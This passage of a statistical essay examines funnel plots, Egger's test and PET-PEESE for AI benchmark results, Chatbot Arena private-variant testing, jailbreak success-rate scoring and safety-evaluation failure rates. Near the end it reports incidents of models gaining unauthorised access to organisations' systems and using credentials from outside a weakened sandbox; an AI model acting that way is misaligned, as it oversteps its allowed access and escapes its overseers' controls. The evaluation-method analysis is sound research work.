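| Attention | Multi-query | PEESE | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | 0.038 |

Five of the ten Egger *p*-values are below 0.05. Liu and colleagues conclude that the corrected effects are modest and that the check leaves their main findings unchanged.

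Six points are well below the usual minimum of ten, and they are not independent, because the same collection of models produced all of them. Liu and colleagues found that performance varied along two main dimensions, general language ability and coding ability. If the errors on each pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all six would be only as precise as an average of about 1.7 independent results.

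The ten regressions also overlap. Each compares one option with all the others, so anything that favours RMSNorm counts against the other kinds of normalisation. If the listed options cover every model, each benchmark has at most seven independent comparisons. Design choices also tend to occur together. Meta's Llama models, for instance, use both RoPE and RMSNorm, so an advantage of that family could appear in both rows.

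A more basic difficulty is that Liu and colleagues calculated all six differences from one database, so a gap in the funnel plot can't be a benchmark result that somebody withheld. Developers may well have kept weak models private, but that would affect all six benchmarks together, so comparing noisy benchmarks with precise ones is a poor way to detect it.

The standard errors are also a problem because, in a regression across models, the standard error of a difference normally depends on how widely the models scatter around the trend, and much less on the number of questions. A simple prediction of scores from parameters and training text was off by an average of 3.4 points on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, and 11.0 points on GSM8k, for which the study lists about 8,000. GSM8k would therefore probably give the less precise result, despite having more questions.

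This can create a slope without any selection. Suppose 40 models use an option, 52 don't, and the option raises scores on every benchmark by 0.4 standard deviations of the scatter. Ignoring the adjustments for size and training text, the gain's standard error is √(1/40 + 1/52), or 0.21 standard deviations. On a benchmark with a scatter of 4 points, the gain is 1.6 points, with a standard error of 0.84. With a scatter of 12 points, the gain is 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. The Egger intercept is 0.4/0.21, or 1.9, and PET gives a corrected effect of zero, so an option that improved every benchmark would look like publication bias.

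The choice between PET and PEESE doesn't follow the usual rule either. The PET intervals for RMSNorm and grouped-query attention exclude zero, which calls for PEESE, yet the table reports PET for both. The choice follows the Egger *p*-value. All six rows below 0.10 use PEESE, and all four above it use PET. PET usually makes the larger correction, so the table applies the stronger correction where the evidence of asymmetry is weaker. Readers can't check the choice for the other PEESE rows because the table gives no PET estimates for them. The table also omits the sign of the Egger coefficient, so readers can't tell whether the noisier benchmarks showed larger or smaller effects. The multi-query entry, which the table flags, has an interval of zero width, so it is hard to treat as an estimate.

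Architecture may still have only modest effects, but PET-PEESE adds very little evidence for that, and controlled experiments would add more. Liu and colleagues trained small models to check their findings on code and web text, and largely confirmed them, but did not do the same for architecture. They also acknowledge that the database may reflect which models developers chose to release and which designs were popular at the time.

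### Versions of the test for dependent results

Analysts who want to keep several results from each study can use versions of Egger's test that allow for dependence. In *Evaluating meta-analytic methods to detect selective reporting* (2021), Rodgers and Pustejovsky simulated studies that each compared two groups on several correlated outcomes. Egger's test gave too many false positives when they treated the outcomes as independent. The false-positive rate stayed at the intended level when they picked one outcome per study, averaged the outcomes within each study, or used a multilevel model or cluster-robust standard errors.

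Averaging is the simplest of these. If three results each have a standard error of 3 points and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 2.4 points by the earlier formula for the variance of an average. Treating the results as independent would give 1.7 points.

The cluster-robust version fits the ordinary regression but calculates the uncertainty of *a* from whole clusters, which are groups of results that may depend on each other:

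Var(*a*) ≈ Σ_clusters (Σ_results *w* *x* *e*)² / (Σ_all *w* *x*²)²

Here *w* is 1/SE², *x* is a result's standard error minus the weighted average standard error, and *e* is how far the result lies above or below the fitted line. The formula sums the terms in each cluster before squaring, so two results with equal standard errors that miss the line by the same amount on the same side contribute twice as much variance as they would in separate clusters. The formula allows any degree of correlation within a cluster but assumes that different clusters are independent. It is unreliable with few clusters unless the analyst applies a small-sample correction.

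These versions control false alarms better than they detect selection. *Evaluating Meta-Analytic Methods to Detect Outcome Reporting Bias* (Rodgers and Pustejovsky, 2019), an earlier poster on the simulations, reports that at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had adequate power only when the true effect was 0.5 standard deviations, true effects varied little and the censoring of non-significant results was strongest. Power was particularly poor at true effects of 0 and 0.8. Averaging is simpler than the cluster-robust version and had the same power.

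The multilevel version did much worse in another simulation. Fernández-Castilla, Declercq and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Selection Bias in Meta-Analyses with Multiple Outcomes*, added two random terms to the regression, one for differences between studies and one for differences between results in the same study. They simulated 15, 30 or 70 studies with three results each and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%. The actual rate averaged about 37%, and was 11.7% when the true effect was zero and 67.2% when it was 0.8 standard deviations. Power reached 80% in under a quarter of the conditions, and even high power is of little use when a test gives so many false alarms.

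The false alarms probably came from the built-in link between a standardised difference and its standard error, because they became more frequent as the true effect grew, as they did in the simulations by Zwetsloot and colleagues. Fernández-Castilla and colleagues also tried a multilevel version that used the number of subjects as its predictor. Its false-alarm rates stayed acceptable throughout, but its average power was only 11%, barely above the 10% that false alarms alone would produce. An analyst therefore has to deal with dependence and the built-in link separately, and may have little power left afterwards.

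Pustejovsky (2022), in *Selective outcome reporting in meta-analysis of dependent effect size estimates*, lists common sources of dependence: several outcomes for the same people, repeated follow-ups, several treatments compared with one control group, and several correlations from one sample. Most of these have close counterparts in AI research. For example, comparing several methods with one baseline is like comparing several treatments with one control group. Dependence in AI research is difficult to handle because results in different papers are often dependent too.

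| Source of dependence | How to form clusters | Where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions | Put all results from one question set together | Everybody uses the same benchmark |
| Same models on many benchmarks | Put all results for one model together | Different models also share benchmarks |
| Variants of one base model | Put the whole family together | A few families supply most results |
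| Copied scores | Keep the original and delete the copies | Nobody can trace the original |

When a collection contains the same models on the same benchmarks, each result shares either a model or a benchmark with many others. Clustering by paper doesn't account for either link, and merging all clusters that share a model or benchmark can leave only one cluster. The six differences for each option in the study by Liu and colleagues form a single cluster because they all come from the same set of models, so no cluster-robust test can be used on them. *Addressing selective reporting bias in meta-analysis of dependent effect sizes* (Chen and Pustejovsky, 2026) explains newer methods for dependent results, including selection models, but these can't create independent evidence either.

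### Inclusion rules to write before collecting scores

An analyst who chooses results after seeing them can produce almost any funnel plot. The rules for selecting results in a meta-analysis of whether a training method improves mathematics scores could read as follows.

1. Include only comparisons of this method with standard training on the same base model, scored on mathematics questions with checkable answers. Treat a positive gain as the result developers would want to publish.
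2. Include only base models released within one 12-month period. Record the test date where the paper gives it and the publication date where it doesn't, and repeat the analysis on papers with a stated test date.
3. Require the same reasoning setting, access to tools and number of attempts for both models in a comparison. Exclude papers that don't report them.
4. Trace every score to the group that ran the test, and enter it once. Exclude scores of unknown origin.
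5. If a group reports several versions of the method, take the one it named as its main version before testing, or choose one at random. Never choose by score.
6. Put results in the same cluster if they share questions, a base model or a baseline run. Average the results within each cluster, using a correlation chosen in advance.
7. Measure the difficulty of each question set by the score of one reference model that is not part of any comparison. Continue only if both the easier and the harder half include large and small tests.
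8. Count the clusters that remain. If there are fewer than ten, report the results without running Egger's test.

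## How different kinds of withholding affect the test

Egger's test can detect withheld results only if the withholding inflates imprecise results more than precise ones. We have good reasons to expect this in medicine. A large trial involves many hospitals, a funder and usually a public registry, so people notice if its results never appear, while a trial of 40 patients run by a single researcher can go unpublished unnoticed. Small studies also need more luck to reach statistical significance, as in the simulation of models A and B. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) argues similarly that, for AI systems that diagnose brain disorders, accuracy varies more in small samples and research teams are more likely to publish the high figures.

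These reasons are weaker for benchmarks. The benchmark's author fixes the number of questions, and a developer can leave out a score on a large benchmark as easily as one on a small benchmark. Developers also often care more about rank than about statistical significance. If first place takes a score of 72%, a model needs 72% on a large test as much as on a small one. (Researchers who look for safety failures may have the opposite incentive and withhold reassuring results.)

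The shape of the funnel plot therefore depends on the rule people follow when they withhold results.

### Publishing the best of several tries

Egger's test works well when each team makes *N* equally good tries and publishes only the highest score. "Equally good" means that all the tries have the same true score μ and differ only by chance. If their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected published score is:

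μ + *c* × SE

Here *c* is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The equation describes a line with slope *c* on the funnel plot, so the Egger intercept estimates *c*.

| Tries per team | *c* | Average inflation at SE of 1 point | Average inflation at SE of 5 points | Chance that Egger's test gives *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 2.8 | about 10% |
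| 5 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 5.8 | about 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 7.7 | about 80% |

The last column assumes ten published results with the standard errors from the worked example, and uses the version of the test that doesn't let the scatter fall below sampling error. On the plot, the funnel leans to the right as it widens. It is also narrower than it should be, because the best of ten tries varies only 0.59 times as much as a single try. The invented gains in the worked example fit this pattern almost exactly, with an intercept of 1.5 and a scatter of 0.56.

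PET also gives the right answer here, because the relation is a straight line. Suppose the true gain is 5 points and every team publishes the best of ten tries. With the same ten standard errors, the expected fixed-effect average is 7.4 points, while PEESE gives 6.4 and PET gives 5.0. Under the usual rule, an analyst would normally choose PEESE, the worse of the two corrections, because PET would detect a real effect.

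In practice, the tries may share some of their error. If a team runs a model ten times on the same 100 questions, the choice of questions affects all ten scores equally, so the team can select only on the randomness in the answers. In Miller's example, the standard error from that randomness was 4.1 points, compared with a total standard error of 5.0, so the best of ten runs would be inflated by 6.3 points instead of 7.7.

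The number of tries may also depend on the size of the test. Suppose teams run a small, cheap test with a standard error of 5 points ten times, but run a large, expensive one with a standard error of 1 point only once. Scores on the small tests are inflated by 7.7 points, and scores on the large ones are not inflated. The Egger intercept is 1.9, and the PET estimate is 1.9 points below the true score.

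A slope of this kind doesn't require unpublished studies. In the model that Saidi and colleagues use, a team that keeps adjusting its system against the same test data inflates its accuracy by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size. The standard error is also proportional to 1/√*n*, so this overfitting produces a straight line on the funnel plot too. In their two simulated problems, it would contribute 0.9 and 2.1 to the Egger intercept even if every team published. (Systems trained on less data are also less accurate, which pulls the slope the other way.)

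### Publishing only above a fixed score

Suppose each team tests once and publishes only if it scores above 72, perhaps because a rival already has 72. The results depend on whether the true score is below or above 72.

| Standard error (points) | Share published, true score 70 | Average published score | Share published, true score 74 | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72.4 | 98% | 74.1 |
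| 2 | 16% | 73.1 | 84% | 74.6 |
| 5 | 34% | 75.3 | 66% | 76.8 |

If only scores above 72 are published and the true score is 74, small tests are withheld more often than large ones, as in medicine. Large tests are withheld most often when the true score is 70, because a precise test rarely scores above 72 by chance. Published scores still rise with the standard error, since the few precise results above 72 are only just above it.

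The regression finds this slope but misestimates the true score, because as the standard error approaches zero, the average published score approaches the threshold of 72 rather than the true score of 70. With the ten standard errors from the worked example, the expected Egger intercept is 0.7 and the PET estimate is 71.6. An analyst would think the correction had removed the bias when most of it remained.

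The test would also usually miss the slope. With ten results, the version used above would give *p* below 0.05 less than 10% of the time. The classical version would do so roughly half the time, because the threshold greatly reduces the scatter, which lowers that version's *p*-values. A reader who looks at the plot may do better than either, since the points stop abruptly at a vertical line at 72, the rival's published score. Differences in method or difficulty would not easily explain such a sharp edge there.

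### Withholding that leaves little or no slope

As explained earlier, Egger's test can't be used when all the standard errors are equal, however strong the selection. If every team uses the same 500-question benchmark and publishes the best of ten tries, every score is inflated by about 3 points, but the funnel plot still shows the same horizontal row of dots it would show without selection.

Teams may also choose between variants that really differ. If the true scores of a team's variants have a standard deviation of τ, the best-scoring of *N* variants will on average score this far above the team's average variant:

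*c* × √(τ² + SE²)

With ten variants and a τ of 5 points, that gain is 7.8 points at a standard error of 1 and 10.9 points at a standard error of 5. The slope is about 0.8, half the slope for equally good tries, and it gets flatter as τ grows. On the plot, the whole funnel moves to the right and leans only slightly. Much of the gain is real. At a standard error of 1, the chosen variant is 7.5 points better than the average one, and only 0.3 points are luck. At a standard error of 5, half the gain is quality and half is luck. If the test was precise, the published score is therefore close to correct for the chosen model, but it is a poor guide to what the same training method would produce next time.

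A developer can also leave out a whole benchmark, for example by reporting coding and mathematics but not a safety test. The funnel plots for coding and mathematics don't change. The plot for the safety test has one fewer point, and if every developer leaves the test out, there is no plot. Checking results tables for blank cells is more likely than Egger's test to reveal the omission.

Finally, companies may decide what to publish before they run the public evaluation. Suppose they learn from extensive private testing whether each new method truly helps, and publicly evaluate only those that do. If true gains across all methods average zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, half the methods are never publicly evaluated and the rest have an average true gain of 4.0 points. That average is the same for small and large public evaluations, so the expected Egger intercept is zero. The plot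 looks like an ordinary funnel centred on 4, with extra spread at the top.

Withholding could also tilt the funnel in the opposite direction, so that large tests show bigger gains than small ones. A company's press office might block disappointing results from large official evaluations, while its researchers post all their small pilot tests. If the true gain is zero, the small tests average zero, but large tests with a standard error of 1 point, published only when positive, average 0.8. The slope is then slightly negative. Sterne and colleagues advise that publication bias is unlikely when small studies show less benefit. That makes sense for randomised trials, but here it would lead a reader to dismiss real suppression.

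### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection in AI is from the voting site Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena). In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that developers could test several private variants of a model there, see the ratings, and put only the best one on the public leaderboard. Some of the researchers work for the AI company Cohere, which had models on the site and had complained that its models appeared in too few votes.

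The site's published data did not include the private variants, so the researchers collected 5,864 pairs of answers between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had developed each one. From the replies, they attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google, but none to academic laboratories. Some attributions may be wrong because they rely on the models identifying their developers correctly. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that one provider tested 27 variants before publishing one model, which entered the leaderboard in second place.

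To estimate the advantage, Singh and colleagues drew the true ratings of imaginary variants from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,200 and recorded the highest. With ten variants, the highest was about 100 points above the mean. However, an appendix to the paper gives a gain of only 50 points from 20 variants. By the formula for *c*, the first figure requires the variants' true ratings to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second requires 27. The estimated gain therefore depends almost entirely on how much the variants are assumed to differ.

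They also ran two live experiments. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. In the second, they submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread in the simulation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this gain would shrink as new votes came in. It also said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several variants, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. A separate technical note, *Feedback on Figure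 7*, argued that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

The operators are right about the effect of luck. According to Singh and colleagues' appendix, the standard error of a rating is about 347/√(votes), or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of ten identical variants would therefore gain about 10 points by chance, and the best of 27 about 13. For 50 variants the appendix gives 17.7 points, but its approximation is too high for that number, and the exact value of *c* gives 14.

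The gap between the identical copies could also be chance. LMArena gives their ratings as 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20. If these are 95% intervals, the 15-point gap is about one standard error of the difference. The 38-point gap between the two different versions would be 2.2 standard errors if those ratings were equally uncertain, which suggests that at least part of it was real.

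The two sides disagree most when the variants really differ in quality. In the appendix's example, the true ratings of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each and the exact *c*, the winner's rating would be about 47 points above the average variant, with 43 points reflecting a real difference and 4 due to luck. Singh and colleagues count all 47 points as bias, while the operators would count only the 4 due to luck. The operators' figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use the winning model, provided the developer releases that exact model. But Singh and colleagues have a point when it comes to comparing developers. In another of their simulations, a developer with weaker models on average outranks a stronger rival because it can choose among several variants and the rival submits only one.

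The developer may also release a different model from the one it submitted for evaluation. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick entry "was a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Developers who test private variants get data as well as ratings, because they can see the prompts that users send. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of data from the site. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. Its score on MMLU didn't improve. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so it is weak evidence of how real users would vote.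 That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows how a model can get better at one kind of test without getting better in general.

### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, suggesting three at a time. The operators chose to label scores instead. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena (2025) marked the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site replaced this with a "preliminary" label for any model tested anonymously before release.

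Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, still lets developers test several private variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant. They can't stop a test of a model that is already public, and Arena publishes that score when the test is complete. Access to the votes seems to have narrowed, since Arena promised in its 2025 policy to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July of that year and now promises only a portion of the data.

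The labels reduce the effect of luck, but developers can still choose among variants that really differ. Some luck may also remain. If the pre-release votes stay in the rating, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones removes only two-fifths of its effect.

### Could a funnel plot have revealed the private testing?

Egger's test would almost certainly not detect the inflation in leaderboard ratings that comes from publishing only the best of several variants. Consider an unrealistically favourable case with 200 public models, each the best of 27 identical variants after 3,000 votes. Half of them have just reached the leaderboard, and the other half have since collected 30,000 votes. The new models' ratings are too high by 12.7 points on average, and the older ones' by only 1.3, because their later votes were not selected. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 80 points,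 this 11.4-point difference between the groups has a standard error of 11.3. A test at the 5% level would detect the inflation about one time in six.

The real leaderboard was a worse case because only a few companies tested many variants, and because the number of votes depended on the rating. Under the 2025 policy, the site showed the top ten models more often, which makes high ratings more precise and tilts the funnel one way. New models are often better than old ones and have had less time to collect votes, which tilts it the other way. Either effect could easily hide or imitate a difference of 11 points.

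The operators could measure the luck by comparing each model's rating from votes before release with its rating from votes afterwards. With 3,000 votes in each period, the standard error of the change is 9 points for one model but 2 points for the average of 20 models, so a typical fall of 13 points would be obvious in the average. This comparison wouldn't show how many variants a developer had tried, or how much it gained by choosing among variants that really differed.

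The table below compares the patterns. Unless noted otherwise, its entries are for ten published results with standard errors from 1 to 5 points, tested at the 5% significance level with the version of Egger's test that doesn't let the scatter fall below sampling error.

| Withholding pattern | Expected slope (Egger intercept) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Only significant gains published, true gain 5 points | 1.6 | Roughly 85% |
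| Best of ten equally good tries | 1.5 | Roughly 80% |
| Best of two equally good tries | 0.6 | About 10% |
| Only scores above 72 published, true score 70 | 0.7 | Under 10% |
| Best of ten variants with truly different scores (τ = 5) | About 0.8 | Low |
| Any selection when all standard errors are equal | Undefined | None |
| Whole benchmark left out | Zero on the remaining plots | No better than the false-alarm rate |
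| Decision based on the true effect, whatever the test's precision | Zero | No better than the false-alarm rate |
| Only disappointing large tests withheld | Slightly negative | Very low, and the sign suggests no suppression |
| Best of 27 identical variants on Chatbot Arena, 200 ratings | 2.6 | About 17%, and lower in realistic conditions |

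## Testing safety evaluations

As of December 5, 2026, no study appears to have run Egger's test on a collection of safety evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety published since 2018, but did not calculate a combined effect because the studies' attacks, judges and scoring rules differed too much for their results to be averaged. An analyst who ran the test anyway would first have to decide which results people want to hide, and for failure rates that depends on who did the testing.

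### Who gains from a high failure rate

A developer looks better when its model's safeguards rarely fail, but a researcher presenting a new way around them needs them to fail often, because an attack that rarely works is hard to publish. Ulurmak and Kurban suspect that failed attacks and failed replications often go unpublished, while developers emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never ran. They conclude that neither attack papers nor developers' reports are an unbiased census. They infer this from incentives and don't measure the size of either bias.

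Developers sometimes publish bad results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The company had already disclosed three of them, and found the fourth after noticing that its first search had missed some transcripts. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing uncertainty after such incidents. A low failure rate reported by a developer is therefore not suspect in itself, but these disclosures don't show what else the company measured.

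Pooling developers' results with outside researchers' attack papers can hide selective publication in both. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 20%, and the developer's teams and outside researchers run the same kind of test equally often, on either 100 or 1,600 fresh cases. The developer publishes only results below 20%, and the researchers publish only results above it. If the errors are normally distributed, the published averages are as follows.

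| Cases | Standard error (points) | Developer's average | Researchers' average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 16.8% | 23.2% | 20.0% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 19.2% | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| Egger intercept | | −0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

Half of all the results are missing, yet the pooled funnel plot looks the same as if everyone had published everything, because the developer's results form the lower half of a normal distribution and the researchers' form the upper half. The pooled average is also right, but only because the two groups are the same size. If the developer's results outnumbered the researchers' by three to one, the pooled intercept would be −0.4 and the small tests would average 18.4%.

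Using a separate plot for each kind of author is only a partial remedy, because the test has little power when each plot has few results. With ten results per plot and the standard errors from the worked example, an intercept of 0.8 from this kind of selection would be significant at the 5% level only about 15% of the time.

Access to the models also affects which failures researchers can find. Anyone can inspect and modify an open model's weights (its internal numbers), while outsiders can only send requests to a closed model. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that open models may have more published failures because they are easier to test. If small academic groups mostly test open models and companies run large tests on their own closed ones, the small tests will show higher failure rates even if nobody withholds results.

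### Why low failure rates look precise

As with scores, a failure rate near zero has a small standard error. With 200 cases, failure rates of 1%, 5% and 20% have standard errors of 0.7, 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points. Higher rates therefore look less precise, and the raw Egger intercept tends to be positive. Withholding bad results from small tests should make the intercept negative, so the artefact can mask the suppression that readers of developers' reports worry about.

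In a hypothetical example, five models have true failure rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Each model is tested once on 200 cases and once on 800, and every result equals the true rate, which removes the effect of chance. With all ten results published, the classical version of Egger's test gives an intercept of +8.8 (*p* = 0.004). If the developers withhold the 200-case results for the two worst models, at 15% and 20%, the intercept rises to +9.8 (*p* = 0.017) instead of turning negative.

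Sorting the results by number of cases is more informative. The three remaining small tests average 5.3% and the five large ones 10.2%, a gap in the direction suppression would produce. But the models differ so much that the gap is little more than one standard error, so it would not be convincing evidence either. Comparing small and large tests of the same model would be more informative still, because the 15% and 20% models now have only a large test each.

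Using log odds reverses the artefact, as it does for scores. The three standard errors become 0.71, 0.32 and 0.18, so the intercept tends to be negative, and a complete set of honest results could look as if unfavourable ones had been withheld.

### Tests with no failures

Many safety tests end with no failures at all, and log odds don't exist for a rate of zero. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of failures and 0.5 to the number of safe responses. For no failures in *n* cases, this gives:

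log odds = ln(0.5 / (*n* + 0.5))

SE = √(1/0.5 + 1/(*n* + 0.5))

The first term under the square root is always 2, and the second is tiny unless the test is very small, so the standard error is about √2, or 1.4, no matter how many cases the test had.

| Result | Log odds | Standard error | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | −4.6 | 1.4 | about 6% |
| 0 of 500 | −6.9 | 1.4 | about 0.6% |

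The upper limits come from the "rule of three". If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The larger test's upper limit is therefore about a tenth of the smaller test's, yet both results appear at the same height on the funnel plot.

Five failures in 50 cases have log odds of −2.2 and a standard error of 0.47, so this result appears three times as precise as a clean result from 500 cases and gets nine times the weight in a fixed-effect average. The clean results gather at the bottom of the plot, on the side of low failure rates. Withholding bad results from small tests would give the plot much the same shape.

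The 0.5 is also a convention. Adding 0.1 instead would move the result of 0 of 500 to −8.5, with a standard error of 3.2. A conclusion about suppression that depends on clean tests can therefore depend on this choice. The arcsine scale needs no such correction.

A developer can also easily get a clean result on a small test by repeating it. A model that fails 3% of the time has a 22% chance of passing 50 independent cases without a failure. A developer that ran five such tests would have a 71% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Readers would see only "0 of 50", and a single point has no asymmetry to test. The upper confidence limit of 6% is above the true rate here, so quoting it would mislead readers much less than quoting the zero.

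The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent and that the judge detects every failure. Fifty rewordings of five requests are closer to five independent cases than to fifty, and zero failures in five cases is compatible with a very high failure rate.

### What an attack success rate measures

Papers on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse, usually report an attack success rate. This is the share of harmful requests for which the attempt works, so it is a failure rate for the model. Ulurmak and Kurban list what a reader needs to know to interpret it: what counts as harmful, what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts the attacker gets and when they stop, who judges the responses, how often the defended model refuses harmless requests, and which version and settings the researchers tested. If a paper omits any of these,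 two rates that look comparable may estimate different quantities.

The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend more on how responses are scored than on which attack is used. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests per model, and scored the responses in three ways. The simplest method, which counts any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, gave an average success rate of 68.3% across all attacks and models. A trained classifier gave 20.0%, and a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was gave 26.8%. For one attack, the simplest method counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while the language-model grader counted four. When the researchers read 50 of that attack's responses from one model, they found that 31 only restated the request.

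Neither automated method is consistently stricter than the other. For one attack, the classifier counted no successes and the language model counted 56 in 150. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these responses, so they can't tell which method was more accurate.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, did compare judges with people. Six automated judges graded two sets of responses, 400 in one and 330 in the other, that humans had already labelled. The best judge agreed with the human labels on 92% and 95% of the responses. Another agreed on 85.5% of the second set, which sounds respectable, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successful attacks were successes according to the human labels. From Mu's figures, it counted about 85 successes where the humans found 73, and about 30 of the 85 were wrong. (Each set came from a team that had also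 built one of the six judges, though the same judge did best on both.)

False positives inflate the reported failure rate most when failures are rare. Even the best judge wrongly counted 5.8% of the harmless responses in the first set as failures. If a model failed in 1% of cases, and the judge caught every failure but had this false-positive rate, the reported failure rate would be 1% + 0.99 × 5.8%, or 6.7%. More test cases would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 1%. The false-positive rate would probably be lower for a model that mostly gives plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so a correction for false positives can't simply be carried over from one test to another.

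The number of attempts can change the result just as much. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. When they changed the number of responses allowed to two attacks, and also how one of them searched, the attack that had led by 32 points trailed by 50. In another experiment, they sent one model the original requests 100 times each, with no attack. The simplest scoring method counted at least one success for every request, and a language model used as a scorer did so for half of them.

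Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the success rate after many attempts. In a table of ten models, Ulurmak and Kurban give Claude Opus 4.5 scores that correspond to a success rate of 5% after one attempt and 63% after 100. Starting from 5%, the formula would give more than 99% after 100 attempts. The gap is probably partly because some requests are much harder than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones mostly fail. The two figures may also come from tests that differ in more than the number of attempts.

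The number of attempts per request can create a small-study effect when researchers can collect only a fixed number of responses. Suppose two groups each collect 5,000 responses from the same model, and every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. One group tries 5,000 requests once each and expects a success rate of 1%, with a standard error of 0.14 points. The other tries 50 requests 100 times each and expects 63% of them to succeed at least once, with a standard error of 6.8 points. The line through these two results has a slope of about 9, far steeper than the slopes from withholding in the previous section, even though both groups published everything and the model was equally safe in both tests.

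A developer can also withhold the result for whichever number of attempts looks worse. In Ulurmak and Kurban's table of sources, seven of the ten models had a published one-attempt result and only two had a published 100-attempt result. The count of two needs checking, because their table of scores flags only one 100-attempt figure as an estimate. Ulurmak and Kurban treat this as a gap in the public record and draw no conclusion about motives. Egger's test on the remaining results would not reveal the gap, just as it would not reveal an omitted benchmark.

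Even groups that use the same benchmark may not run the same test. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run the code for 31 safety benchmarks from late 2022 to late 2024, and only 39% worked without changes. Some had stopped working after an update to a software library they relied on. Groups that repair the code in different ways may get different failure rates, and readers can't tell this from a paper that gives only the benchmark's name.

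### Two failure rates from November 2026

Anthropic tested whether its models would break out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

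The rounded failure rates, 3.1% and 3.3%, narrow down the number of scenarios but don't determine it. If Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each went through the same number of scenarios once, there were at least 359, the smallest number that can produce both rates. With 359 scenarios, the counts would be 11 and 12 failures. If the numbers of scenarios differed, one failure in 32 and one in 30 could produce these rates.

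With 359 scenarios, each of the two rates has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points is too small to show which model is safer. To make a gap of 0.2 points significant at the 5% level, Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model if the two models' failures were unrelated. In the most favourable case, where Mythos 5.2 failed only in scenarios where Opus 5.5 also failed, about 1,900 shared scenarios would be enough. The drop from 39%, however, would be nearly four standard errors even with 30 scenarios per model.

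Egger's test is no help with these figures, as the checks from earlier sections show.

| Check | The sandbox results |
|---|---|
| At least ten independent results | Three, all from one developer |
| Largest variance more than 4 times the smallest | About 8 times if every model had the same number of scenarios, but only because 39% is closer to 50% |
| True effects comparable | No, since 39% and 3% are clearly different rates |
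| Each model entered once | Enter Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2, not both |
| Failures counted the same way | Needs the judge, the attempts per scenario and the rule for a failure |

The variance check is misleading here because these results pass it even though they are all the same size. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Someone collecting failure rates might still add Fable 5.2's results as a separate model.

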